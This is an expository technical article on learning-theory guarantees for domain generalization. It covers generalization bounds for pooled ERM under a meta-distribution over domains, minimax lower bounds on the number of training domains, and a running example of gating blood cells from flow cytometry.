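# Domain generalization bounds from a distribution over training domains

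## What does it mean to predict well on a new domain drawn from a distribution over domains?

In domain generalization, a learner receives labelled examples from several sources, such as the patients of one hospital, and must produce a predictor that works on a new source, such as the next patient, for which it has no labelled examples. Researchers call each source a *domain*, or sometimes an *environment* or *task*, and define it as a probability distribution over pairs of an input and a label. Classical learning theory explains why a predictor fitted to a sample does well on further examples from the same distribution, but gives no reason to expect this on a different distribution. Any guarantee for a new domain therefore needs an assumption that relates it to the old ones. The field began with the assumption that the domains are themselves random draws from a distribution over domains.

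### Labelling the cells of a new patient

The problem comes from clinical blood analysis. A flow cytometer measures physical and chemical attributes of single cells, so one patient's data set is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each attribute. Before a pathologist can use the table, someone has to pick out the relevant cells, which for leukaemia are the lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell. An expert does this by hand, drawing lines or polygons on a series of two-dimensional scatter plots to cut away the unwanted cells, a process called gating. A modern laboratory sees dozens of cases a day.

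Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, proposed learning to do this from the records of past patients, whose cells experts have already gated. Lymphocytes tend to have low side scatter and high CD45 in every patient. But the clouds of points shift from patient to patient, partly for biological reasons and partly because of how the laboratory took the measurements, so a boundary that suits one patient may be in the wrong place for another. The data came from 35 patients, 10 for training and 25 for testing, with 10,000 to 100,000 cells each.

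Muandet and colleagues introduced the name "domain generalization" in 2013, according to *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), the much longer journal version of the 2011 work.

### Drawing domains, then drawing examples

We write μ for a distribution over domains, or meta-distribution. It assigns probabilities to whole distributions, just as an ordinary distribution assigns probabilities to numbers. The data arise in two stages.

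1. Draw N domains P₁, …, P_N independently from μ. (Ten patients walk into the clinic.)
2. From each domain Pᵢ, draw n labelled examples independently. (The laboratory measures n cells of each patient, and an expert labels them.)

At test time, the same process draws a new domain from μ, independently of the training domains, and then n_T inputs from that domain, whose labels stay hidden. In the cell experiment, N was 10 and n_T was the full size of a test patient's data set, but n was only 1,000 because the researchers subsampled each training patient's cells to save computing time.

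In the 2017 preprint of the journal paper, Blanchard and colleagues credit the sampling scheme to Jonathan Baxter, who developed it in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Learning to Learn via Multiple Task Sampling* (1997) and *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). Baxter wanted a learner to use many related tasks to find a good class of predictors for tasks of that kind, and then to train on labelled examples of the new task. His standard example is character recognition, where a preprocessing step that removes small rotations helps with every character. The 2011 paper kept the sampling scheme but gave the learner no labels for the new task. This makes the problem harder, because a learner with enough labels can always learn the new task from those labels alone.

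(Readers who go to the originals should watch the letters. Baxter writes n for the number of domains and m for the examples in each, and several later papers follow him.)

Independence between domains matters more than independence within them. The 2021 paper also treats a looser model in which the N data sets are independent of one another but the observations within each may depend on each other in any way.

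### Average domain risk

Take a predictor f and a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. For classification the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of f on a single domain P is its expected loss there, R_P(f). Averaging that over the domains that μ can produce gives the *average domain risk*:

$$R_\mu(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

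For the cells, this is the chance that f mislabels a random cell of a random new patient. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows μ. The available estimate is the training error, averaged over the examples of each domain and then over domains:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_{ij}),y_{ij}\big).$$

Training error can be well below average domain risk. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a fixed rule mislabels 1% of the cells in 90% of patients and 41% of the cells in the other 10%. Its average domain risk is 5%. Ten training patients will include nobody from the difficult 10% with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, in which case the training error is close to 1%. Measuring a million cells per patient would not change this, because more cells improve the estimate for those ten patients but add no information about the difficult group.

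When f looks only at the input x, its average domain risk equals its risk on the mixture of all domains weighted by μ. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls this mixture the "average" domain. The goal then resembles that of ordinary learning, but the training examples are not independent draws from the mixture. For example, ten thousand cells from ten patients are not independent draws, because cells from the same patient share that patient's characteristics.

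A predictor may use the unlabelled sample from the new domain as well as x, as in marginal transfer learning. Its risk then also depends on the sample size n_T, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the new domain's distribution of x. The risk of a predictor that uses only x does not depend on n_T.

### How domains differ, and which problems are close by

Each domain's joint distribution is the product of the *marginal* P(X), which is the distribution of inputs, and the *posterior* P(Y|X), which is the distribution of labels for a given input. Domains can differ in either or both.

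Photographs and paintings of dogs differ mainly in the marginal. The pixels look different, but a picture of a dog is labeled "dog" in either style. Since 2011, most research has moved from blood cells to image collections like these, where, as Zhu and colleagues point out, one classifier does well on all the domains. They contrast this with language, where the domains can be human annotators who may read the same sentences and disagree about which are offensive. The marginal is then the same across domains, but the posterior differs. If half of the annotators call a sentence offensive and half don't, any rule that sees only the text will be wrong for half of them, however much data it has. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) calls the first kind of variation covariate shift and the second concept shift.

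The two-stage model allows both at once. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) explicitly puts no restriction on how two domains from μ may differ. A guarantee that assumes so little will apply widely, but the best achievable average risk may be poor, as with the annotators.

Domain generalization shares much of its vocabulary with three related problems. Domain adaptation aims for low risk on one fixed target domain, usually with unlabelled inputs from that domain available during training. Multi-task learning tries to improve the predictors for the training domains themselves and does not consider new domains. Research on covariate shift assumes that the training and test domains have the same posterior and differ only in the marginal, an assumption the two-stage model does not require.

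### The bound for a single distribution

The guarantees for new domains build on a much older one. Suppose there is one domain P and a sample of n independent examples from it, and let F be the class of predictors available to the learner. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in F satisfies

$$R_P(f)\;\le\;\hat R_P(f)+2\,\mathcal{R}_n(F)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

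The first term is the training error. The last term is sampling error, which would be needed even for one predictor fixed in advance. It is small because a single example can shift the training average by at most 1/n, so a large deviation would require many examples to err in the same direction by chance. The middle term is needed because the learner picks f after looking at the data. With enough candidates, some f will fit the sample well by luck, so the bound has to hold for all of F at once.

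*Rademacher complexity*, the quantity 𝓡ₙ(F), measures the room for such luck. Attach to each example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and see how well the losses of the best-suited predictor line up with the signs:

$$\mathcal{R}_n(F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\right].$$

If F contains a single predictor, there is nothing to choose and the expectation is zero. If F contains two classifiers, "always lymphocyte" and "never lymphocyte", the expectation is about 0.04 for 100 examples and 0.004 for 10,000. If F is rich enough to get any subset of the examples wrong, it can err exactly where the sign is +1, so the expectation is one half at every sample size. The bound uses twice this value, which is 1, so it is vacuous. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) interpret the quantity similarly in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based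 Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, noting that a class that can fit random labels can also fit spurious patterns.

The *VC dimension* is a cruder measure for classifiers with two labels. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Take the rule "call the cell a lymphocyte if its CD45 level is at least t", with t free. One cell can get either label, depending on t. With two cells at different levels, no t gives the lower one a yes and the higher one a no. So the VC dimension is 1. For a class of VC dimension d, Baxter quotes a version of the bound with explicit constants, in which the gap between true and training error is at most

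$$\sqrt{\frac{32}{n}\left(d\ln\frac{2en}{d}+\ln\frac4\delta\right)}.$$

Setting d = 1 and δ = 0.05 gives a gap of 0.64 at n = 1,000 and 0.075 at n = 100,000. These values are very pessimistic for one adjustable threshold and are not forecasts of the error. The bound is more useful for showing how the gap changes with n and d. Rademacher complexity often gives smaller values because it depends on the sample, whereas the VC dimension has to cover the worst possible distribution. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) cite this advantage in *Domain Adaptation*.

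### What μ is, and what it asks for

μ is an assumption about how domains arise. Nobody observes it. The learner has N draws from it, and even those are visible only through n examples each.

Blanchard and colleagues defend the assumption for blood cells by arguing that nearly every cell type has a known tendency on most attributes, so patients' distributions are roughly similar. This is a fair argument that patients resemble one another, but it does not establish that the patients in a laboratory's archive are independent draws from the same μ as the patients it will see next year, which the theorems also require. An archive from one clinic with one instrument may be a good sample from that clinic's μ but a bad one from μ for the whole country.

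μ may be any distribution over domains, known or unknown, which is why papers in this line call their results "distribution-free." The theory still restricts how domains are sampled. Some restriction is unavoidable because, as Wang and colleagues remark, domain generalization is infeasible with no limits on the target. They also require every domain to stay close to a common reference distribution.

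### Low risk on average, on most domains, or on every domain

Even if we assume μ, "predicts well on a new domain" can mean several things. The invented rule above, with 1% error on most patients and 41% on a tenth of them, shows how these meanings differ.

The weakest claim is that the average error R_μ(f) is small. The invented rule meets a target of 5%. Most of the theory uses this average, which is also the easiest quantity to misread. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) give an example in which an average error of 0.25 means zero error on three-quarters of the domains and complete failure on the rest.

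A guarantee for most domains fixes an acceptable error τ and a small fraction γ, and requires

$$\Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)\le\tau\big]\;\ge\;1-\gamma.$$

The invented rule satisfies this with τ = 1% and γ = 10%. With γ = 5%, it fails for any τ below 41%. This requirement is probably the more natural one for a hospital, since it limits how many patients the rule may let down.

The strongest claim covers every domain in the *support* of μ, meaning every domain μ can produce, however rarely. Random draws alone cannot guarantee this. If one patient in a thousand is of a certain kind, a sample of ten patients will include none of that kind 99% of the time, and the data then won't show whether a rule fails on them. Researchers who want such a guarantee therefore add assumptions about structure. According to Li and colleagues, some assume that every domain is a mixture of known ones, and others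 look for predictors that are invariant, with the same relation to the label in all domains.

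## What does training on pooled data guarantee for a new domain?

The simplest way to use several training domains is to pool the examples, ignore which domain each came from, and choose the predictor in F with the lowest training error. This is pooled empirical risk minimization, or pooled ERM. It gives one predictor for every domain and needs no data from a new domain.

Li and colleagues proved a guarantee for it in 2022. For any meta-distribution μ, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the draw of domains and examples, every f in F satisfies

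$$R_\mu(f)\le\hat R(f)+\underbrace{2\mathcal R_{Nn}(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2Nn}}}_{\text{example terms}}+\underbrace{2\mathcal R_N(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}}_{\text{domain terms}}.$$

Each bracket has the same form as the single-distribution bound, with a complexity term and a sampling term. The sample size is Nn in the example terms but only N in the domain terms. 𝓡_N(F) is the Rademacher complexity on N examples, one from each training domain.

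The inequality holds for all f in F at once, so it applies however the learner chose f. A method designed for domain generalization has the same guarantee as pooled ERM, provided its output lies in F. Pooled ERM just makes the training error as small as F allows.

### From the examples to the training domains

The proof splits the gap between average domain risk and training error at the true risks of the training domains:

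$$R_\mu(f)-\hat R(f)=\Big[R_\mu(f)-\frac1N\sum_{i}R_{P_i}(f)\Big]+\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i}R_{P_i}(f)-\hat R(f)\Big].$$

Theorists of federated learning make the same split. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) uses "participation gap" for the error from clients that took no part in training and "out-of-sample gap" for the error from unseen data of clients that did.

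We first bound the out-of-sample gap with the N domains held fixed. The Nn examples are then independent, though not all from the same distribution. The classical proof still works because its main tool, McDiarmid's inequality, requires only independence. If a quantity depends on k independent inputs, and replacing any one of them changes it by at most 1/k, then it exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−2kt²). Here the quantity is the largest out-of-sample gap over all f in F, and replacing one of the Nn examples changes it by at most 1/(Nn).

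It remains to find the mean of that largest gap. Imagine a second sample from the same N domains, whose average error stands in for the true risk. Swapping an example with its twin in the second sample leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so each difference between twins can carry a random sign. The mean gap is therefore at most the expected complexity on one sample plus the expected complexity on the other. With probability at least 1 − δ,

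$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_{P_i}(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\mathcal R_{Nn}(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2Nn}}.$$

One part of the factor 3 comes from random variation in the gap itself, and the other two come from using the complexity of the actual sample in place of its expected value, which nobody can compute.

### From the training domains to a new one

The same argument bounds the participation gap, with domains in place of examples. Each domain contributes its risk R_{P_i}(f), a number between 0 and 1, so replacing one domain with another draw from μ changes the average by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies with k = N, and the resulting bound does not depend on n.

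Random signs now attach to whole domains, and the complexity that comes out is

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_iR_{P_i}(f)\Big].$$

Since the true risks are unknown, Li and colleagues replace them with something a learner can observe. Each R_{P_i}(f) is the expected loss on one random example (xᵢ, yᵢ) from Pᵢ. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, and taking the best f is a convex operation. Hence

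$$\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i}\sigma_i\,\mathbb E_{P_i}\big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\big]\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{(x_i,y_i)\sim P_i}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i}\sigma_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\Big].$$

On the left, a single f has to correlate with the signs on average over all the examples the domains might produce. On the right, the learner may pick a new f after seeing one example from each domain, which is easier. The right-hand side is the expected value of 𝓡_N(F).

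So a whole domain is at least as informative as one example, and no stronger guarantee holds for every μ. If each domain consists of a single labeled input, repeated, then R_{P_i}(f) is the loss on that example, the two sides are equal, and a thousand examples from the domain are no more informative than one.

### Twenty domains of a thousand examples

With δ = 0.05, the bound holds with probability at least 90%. If N = 20 and n = 1,000, the sampling term is about 0.03 for examples and 0.91 for domains. Adding the complexity terms brings the total above 1, even for a class with only two classifiers, "always lymphocyte" and "never lymphocyte". Error rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative.

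Reducing the domain sampling term to 0.1 takes 9 × ln(40) / (2 × 0.1²) domains, or about 1,660. The image collections that Wang and colleagues use have four domains each, three of them for training. With three training domains (N = 3), the term is 2.4.

Much of this comes from requiring the bound to hold for every predictor in a class. *Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning* (2023) gives a simpler bound for one predictor chosen before anyone sees the data. The probability that its average true error over N sampled clients differs from its average over all clients by more than ε in a given direction is at most exp(−2Nε²), regardless of how much data each client holds. The last column below shows the resulting values at 95% confidence.

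| Training domains N | Sampling term for examples (n = 1,000) | Sampling term for domains | Domain error for one predictor chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1,660 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Even in this easiest case, an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 150 domains. That is still a lot of hospitals.

### The later version of the theorem

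The same researchers, joined by Ondrej Bohdal, revised the work in May 2024 and retitled it *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022). They state the theorem for covariate shift, where all domains share one posterior, although their proof does not use this assumption. They give one version for the expected gap and another that holds with high probability.

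The high-probability form has a single sampling term, 5√(ln(3/δ)/(2Nn)). For twenty domains of a thousand examples that is 0.05, compared with 0.03 plus 0.91 in the 2022 version. But the revised bound can't be right. One counterexample is a single rule, chosen in advance, that labels every cell correctly in half of all patients and every cell wrongly in the other half. (The halves can have different inputs, so covariate shift holds.) Its average domain risk is 0.5, and both complexity terms are zero because there is only one predictor. The bound would then imply that the training error plus 0.05 is at least 0.5 in at least 95% of draws. But among twenty random patients, eight or fewer come from the half it labels wrongly about 25% of the time, and the training error is then 0.4 or less. With 2,000 cells per patient, the bound fails in 41% of draws.

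The revised proof makes a mistake in bounding the participation gap. It bounds the gap's mean over all possible draws of training domains, then applies that bound to the particular domains drawn. A bound for a particular draw requires an extra term of order 1/√N, which the 2022 proof includes. The 2022 constants are therefore the right ones for high-probability statements.

The form for the expected gap has no such problem, and it improves on the 2022 result in one respect. It stops before Jensen's inequality and keeps the complexity over whole domains:

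$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\big(R_\mu(f)-\hat R(f)\big)\Big]\le2\,\mathbb E\big[\mathcal R_{Nn}(F)\big]+2\,\mathcal R^{\mu}_N(F),$$

where 𝓡^μ_N(F) is the expected value, over the draw of domains, of the signed sum of risks in the previous derivation.

### Excess risk

A high average risk can mean that the learner chose badly or that F contains nothing better. To separate these, let f̂ be the predictor that pooled ERM returns and f* the one in F with the lowest average domain risk. The difference R_μ(f̂) − R_μ(f*) is the *excess risk*. It breaks into three pieces:

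$$\big[R_\mu(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)\big]+\big[\hat R(\hat f)-\hat R(f^*)\big]+\big[\hat R(f^*)-R_\mu(f^*)\big].$$

The middle piece is never positive, because f̂ has the lowest training error in F. The last piece averages to zero, because f* does not depend on the sample. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the expected value of the first piece, which the bound above already controls. For most classes in common use, complexity shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the excess risk of pooled ERM falls at the rate

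$$\frac1{\sqrt{Nn}}+\frac1{\sqrt N}.$$

Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.007 + 0.224 for 20,000 labels spread across 20 domains. Spreading the same number of labels across 2,000 domains, ten in each, reduces it to 0.007 + 0.022.

More labels in the same 20 domains shrink only the 0.007. Suppose predictor A has 10% error on every domain, while predictor B is perfect on 80% of domains and always wrong on the rest, so its average risk is 20%. If n is infinite, the learner knows the exact error of both predictors on each training domain. With five training domains, there is a 33% chance that B fails on none of them, in which case pooled ERM picks B. With twenty domains, the chance of picking B falls to 7%.

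Because 𝓡_N(F) is much larger than 𝓡_{Nn}(F), a flexible class raises the error bound more when the target is a new domain than when it is more data from the old ones. Gouk and colleagues conclude that a learner facing a new domain should choose a simpler model or regularize harder. They also prove a lower bound with the same rate, which bears on whether any other learner could succeed with fewer domains.

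These guarantees concern the average error over domains, and pooled ERM will accept high error on some domains to lower that average. Dwork and colleagues note that it selects a predictor with no error on half the domains and 50% error on the other half over one with 30% error on every domain.

### Where the bound is loose

The example terms in the 2022 bound are unnecessary. The first examples from each of the N training domains are independent draws from the mixture of all domains, so the classical theorem for one distribution applies to them directly. The same is true of the second examples, the third, and so on. Averaging over all n such samples shows that the expected gap is at most twice the expected value of 𝓡_N(F), with no term in Nn. Splitting the proof in two therefore doesn't help once Jensen's inequality has reduced each domain to one example. It helps only when the complexity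 term still contains the risks of whole domains, as in the 2024 form for the expected gap.

The difference matters most when the domains are nearly alike. If μ always produces the same domain, the participation gap is exactly zero and the problem is ordinary learning from Nn examples. Yet the domain complexity term is still 1 for a class that can get any subset of examples wrong. With whole-domain risks, every domain has the same risk under a given f, so the signs mostly cancel. The term is then at most about 0.18 for N = 20, though still not zero.

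To do better one has to assume that the domains are similar. Gouk and colleagues measure the distance between two domains by the largest difference in expected value that any function in some chosen set can show between them, a type of distance called an integral probability metric. If the set includes the loss of every f in F, and no two domains in the support of μ are further apart than σ, then no predictor's risk can differ by more than σ between a new domain and the old ones. Both domain terms drop out and σ takes their place:

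$$R_\mu(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\mathcal R_{Nn}(F)+\sigma+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2Nn}}.$$

With σ = 0.05 and twenty domains of a thousand examples each, σ and the sampling term add up to 0.08. The bound holds even for N = 1. But σ has to bound the difference in error between every pair of domains that μ can produce, and twenty domains can't confirm that it does. The rule in the previous section, which has 1% error on most patients and 41% on a tenth of them, requires σ to be at least 0.4.

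Sometimes outside knowledge gives reason to expect a small σ. Suppose two clinics see the same kinds of patients in different proportions, with 30% children in one and 40% in the other. If children are alike in both clinics, and adults are too, σ is at most 0.1. The choice of F can also make σ small. If domains differ only by a transformation of the inputs, σ is small when every predictor in F has nearly the same loss before and after the transformation. This must hold for the whole class, so searching the training data for predictors that happen to be stable doesn't justify the better bound.

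Gouk and colleagues illustrate this by placing small images of handwritten digits in a larger frame. They treated each of the 1,369 possible positions as a domain and sometimes applied a rotation specific to that domain. They varied the number of training domains while keeping the total number of training images constant. A convolutional network with global average pooling, which ignores position, needed very few domains to approach its best achievable error when rotations were rare, and more as they became common. A plain fully connected network approached its best achievable error much more slowly, at the same pace for every rotation rate. The experiment is small, with three random seeds, but it isolates the effect the theorem describes.

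A different assumption removes the domain terms as well. Suppose that all domains share one posterior and that no input is more than ρ times as likely in one domain as in another. The expected excess risk of pooled ERM is then at most

$$2\rho\,\mathbb E\big[\mathcal R_{Nn}(F)\big]+(\rho-1)\,\mathbb E\big[\hat R(\hat f)\big].$$

If the predictor fits its training data perfectly, the last term vanishes, and enough data from a single domain is sufficient. With ρ = 2 and 5% training error, that term adds 0.05. A moderate ρ is conceivable for cells from patients measured on one instrument. For photographs and sketches, ρ is infinite because almost no image could come from both.

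### Using the geometry of the domains

Wang and colleagues object that this line of theory applies tools made for single examples to domains and ignores the structure of the space of domains. Each domain is a probability distribution, and there are natural distances between distributions. They argue that the existing bounds, by ignoring these distances, fail to separate generalization across examples from generalization across domains. They direct this criticism at the 2024 form, whose only sampling term is in Nn. It is weaker against the 2022 form, which already has two separate sampling terms.

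Wang and colleagues' own theorem changes the size of the domain sampling term. In McDiarmid's inequality, replacing one training domain can move the average error by up to 1/N, because errors lie between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues replace 1/N with a quantity that depends on how far apart the domains are. They work with the inputs after a network has encoded them, which they call the representation space, and assume covariate shift. The argument has four steps.

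1. A 2017 theorem of Redko, Habrard and Sebban bounds the difference in risk between two domains by their Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to travel, by the cheapest plan, to turn one distribution into the other. This requires a loss that never changes faster than the distance between points.
2. Let ν be the average domain. The distance between two domains is at most the sum of their distances from ν.
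3. If the space, together with ν, has Ricci curvature of at least K > 0, then a domain D lies within √(2H/K) of ν, where H is the relative entropy of D with respect to ν. For a bell-shaped ν in ordinary flat space, K is one divided by the variance, so a large K means that ν is tightly concentrated.
4. Let C be the largest value, over the domains allowed as targets, of the integral of (dD/dν)² with respect to ν. Then H is at most C − 1. Identical domains give C = 1, and k equally common domains with no inputs in common give C = k.

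Together these steps limit the effect of replacing one domain to √(8(C − 1)/K)/N. The resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ:

$$R_\mu(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\mathcal R_{P_1,\dots,P_N}(F)+\frac2N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal R^{(i)}_n(F)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\ln(2/\delta)}{KN}}\right).$$

Here 𝓡_{P₁,…,P_N}(F) is the complexity over whole domains, and 𝓡ₙ^{(i)}(F) is the ordinary complexity on the sample from domain i. Wang and colleagues call 1/√(C − 1) the invariance of the representation. The rate in N is still 1/√N, with a constant that shrinks as the domains become more alike or the curvature grows. In their experiments, more strongly curved representations mostly had a smaller gap between training error and error on an unseen domain. They present this only as supporting evidence, because training accuracy changed too.

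The new constant does not always improve the bound. With the constants in the proofs, the domain sampling term is smaller than the one from 2022 only if K > 8(C − 1). For two equally common domains with no shared inputs, C = 2, so K must be above 8. The example term is also larger, because it falls with 1/√n instead of 1/√(Nn). For twenty domains of a thousand examples each, it is about 0.13, compared with 0.03 in the 2022 bound.

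Rare domains make the comparison worse. If μ produces a kind of domain one time in a thousand, and no other domain shares its inputs, then C is at least 1,000, and K would have to be about 8,000. The definition of C allows dropping such a domain from the target family, but then the guarantee no longer covers it. The same domain has little effect on the 2022 bound, since it can add at most 0.001 to the average risk.

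## Can any learner do with fewer training domains?

Pooled ERM ignores which domain each example came from, and the bound on its excess risk shrinks as 1/√N. Comparing the domains, or discarding inputs that behave differently across them, helps a great deal on some meta-distributions. But no learner can beat the 1/√N rate on every μ, as a small example shows.

### Domains with one labelled point

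Suppose again that each domain consists of a single input with a single label, repeated. N domains then give the learner N independent labelled examples from the mixture of all domains, and a new domain is one more draw from that mixture. Learning from N domains is therefore ordinary learning from N examples, and every lower bound for ordinary learning applies. An unlabelled sample from the new domain doesn't help, since it only repeats the input that the learner has to label.

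The bound can be worked out by hand for one input and two predictors, "always lymphocyte" and "never lymphocyte". A fraction (1 + h)/2 of the domains have one label and the rest have the other, and the learner isn't told which label is more common. Picking the rarer label gives an excess risk of h. The learner can do no better than pick the majority label among the N it has seen. With h = 0.1 and N = 100, the majority is misleading about 16% of the time, so the expected excess risk is 0.016. A smaller h makes mistakes more likely but reduces the excess risk from each one. For a given N, the expected excess risk is largest when h is about 0.75/√N, where it is about 0.17/√N.

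If F has VC dimension d, there are d inputs that F can label in every possible way. Let μ pick one of them at random, each with its own unknown common label. Each input turns up in about N/d of the domains, so the learner faces d separate copies of the same problem, and its excess risk is about

$$0.17\sqrt{\frac dN}$$

when N is well above d. This is the classical lower bound of order √(d/N), and it holds for every learner and every n. A linear boundary on nine cell attributes has VC dimension 10. To guarantee an excess risk of 0.05 with such a class, on every μ, takes at least 115 domains or so.

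Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* that N training domains are always at least as useful as N ordinary examples, because any ordinary learner can run on the first example from each domain.

### The minimax rate under covariate shift

In the example above, two domains can give the same input opposite labels. Much of the field assumes covariate shift, which rules this out. Gouk and colleagues prove in the revised version of their paper that the rate survives the restriction. They study the *minimax excess risk*,

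$$M(N,n)=\inf_{A}\;\sup_{\mu}\;\Big\{\mathbb E\big[R_\mu(A(S))\big]-R_\mu(f^*)\Big\},$$

where A is a learner, S is its training data, and f* is the best predictor in F. One player designs the learner, and then an opponent picks the μ on which it does worst.

In the proof, the opponent can choose between two kinds of μ. One kind always produces the same domain, so the problem becomes ordinary learning from Nn examples. The other kind produces only single-point domains.

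1. Choose 2N distinct inputs and give each a random label, which then stays fixed.
2. Let μ draw one of the 2N resulting domains uniformly. Every input has only one label, so all domains share a posterior.
3. The learner sees at most N of the inputs. The labels of the others are coin flips, and it can only guess them.
4. The best predictor in F, chosen with all 2N labels known, fits them as well as F allows. Rademacher complexity measures exactly this.

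The excess risk is then at least 𝓡₂ₙ(F) − ½𝓡ₙ(F) with N as the subscript's n, taking each complexity at its largest value over samples of that size. If the complexity on k examples is c/√k, the first term is 0.71c/√N and the second is 0.50c/√N, which leaves 0.21c/√N. Averaging over the two kinds of μ gives

$$M(N,n)\;\ge\;\text{about }0.1\,c\left(\frac1{\sqrt{Nn}}+\frac1{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The upper bound for pooled ERM is 2c times the same bracket. Gouk and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can substantially outperform ERM in this setting. This is correct for the rate, but the two bounds differ by a factor of about twenty, although the paper describes their constants as relatively close. (The published lower bound is twice as large as the one here, because the proof drops a factor of ½ when it rewrites the zero-one loss.) Since excess risk falls with the square root of N, a factor of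 twenty in risk corresponds to a factor of 400 in the number of domains. The bounds therefore leave room for a learner that has the same rate as ERM but needs far fewer domains. The lower bound's proof also covers only learners that return a member of F, whereas the classical bound has no such condition.

The lower bound is smaller when the domains are more similar. Suppose each domain is a mixture of a common part, with weight 1 − σ, and its own part, with weight σ. The 1/√N in the lower bound then becomes σ/√N. With few domains and a flexible class, the domain term in the lower bound levels off at a fixed fraction of σ, while the upper bound for pooled ERM has σ in its place. If instead no input is more than ρ times as likely in one domain as in another, the lower bound has no term that depends on N alone. It falls as 1/√(Nn), and the upper bound for pooled ERM falls at the same rate when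 F can fit the training data.

Li and colleagues concluded from the 2022 version that anyone who claims a method better than pooled ERM should either prove a faster rate (or at least a better constant) or show that the method's class of predictors can extrapolate to new domains without further data. The second option requires assumptions about how the data arise, and the guarantee depends on those assumptions being right.

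*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about averaging. It gives lower and upper bounds on the error in a new domain. Under some conditions, minimizing the average training error over the source domains (ERM) achieves the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. The learner doesn't need to know or estimate how far the target is from the sources, which matters in practice because it has no data from the target. The paper offers this as an explanation for why specialized methods have struggled to beat ERM on the DomainBed benchmark suite. It also derives a no-free-lunch theorem from the same analysis.

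### The number of domains for a given excess error

*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) allows labels to differ between domains and gives the learner unlimited data from each one. In its hard instance, all domains share the same m inputs, but each domain labels them with its own biased coin flips. The direction of the bias is the same for every domain. The margin h measures how much the domains agree. At h = 1 they all have the same labels, and near h = 0 they split almost evenly. An example would be annotators who read the same sentences and label some of them differently.

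The learner has two things to infer. It must work out each domain's labels from that domain's examples, and then work out the common direction from the domains' labels. With n infinite the first step is free. Wang, Wu and Zhang prove that if d ≥ m and N ≥ d, then for any h between 0 and 1 the worst-case excess risk of the best learner is at least

$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Nh},\;\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{N}}\right),$$

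where c is an absolute constant. Finite n only makes the problem harder, so the bound holds for every n. Setting m = d and solving for N gives the number of domains needed for an excess risk of ε. When the domains may split almost evenly, it is of order d/ε². When they agree by a fixed margin h, it is of order d/(hε).

The instance, as described, doesn't account for the factor m − 1. If every domain labels all m inputs and weights them equally, a majority vote across the N domains on each input keeps the excess risk below about 0.17/√N, however large m is. The risk can grow with m only if each domain is informative about just a few inputs.

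Single-point domains have that property, and they reproduce both parts of the formula. Suppose each of m − 1 inputs has probability p, and the remaining probability is on one input whose label is known. The learner needs to see an input in about 1/h² domains to tell which of its labels is more common. If p = 1/(Nh²), it sees each input about that often and still gets a constant fraction of them wrong. Each mistake adds ph to the excess error, so the total is of order (m − 1)ph = (m − 1)/(Nh). The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so this works only if h is at least √((m − 1)/N). For a smaller h, the opponent does best with p = 1/(m − 1) and a margin of √((m − 1)/N), and the total is of order √((m − 1)/N).

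Wang, Wu and Zhang overstate what the theorem shows when they write that it predicts the failure of future algorithms on benchmarks with few domains, such as ColoredMNIST. This data set has two training domains of handwritten digits in two colours, and the colour agrees with the label at a different rate in each domain. The theorem applies only when there are at least as many domains as the VC dimension, which is far above two for a neural network. It also leaves c unspecified, so it doesn't give a number for any particular data set.

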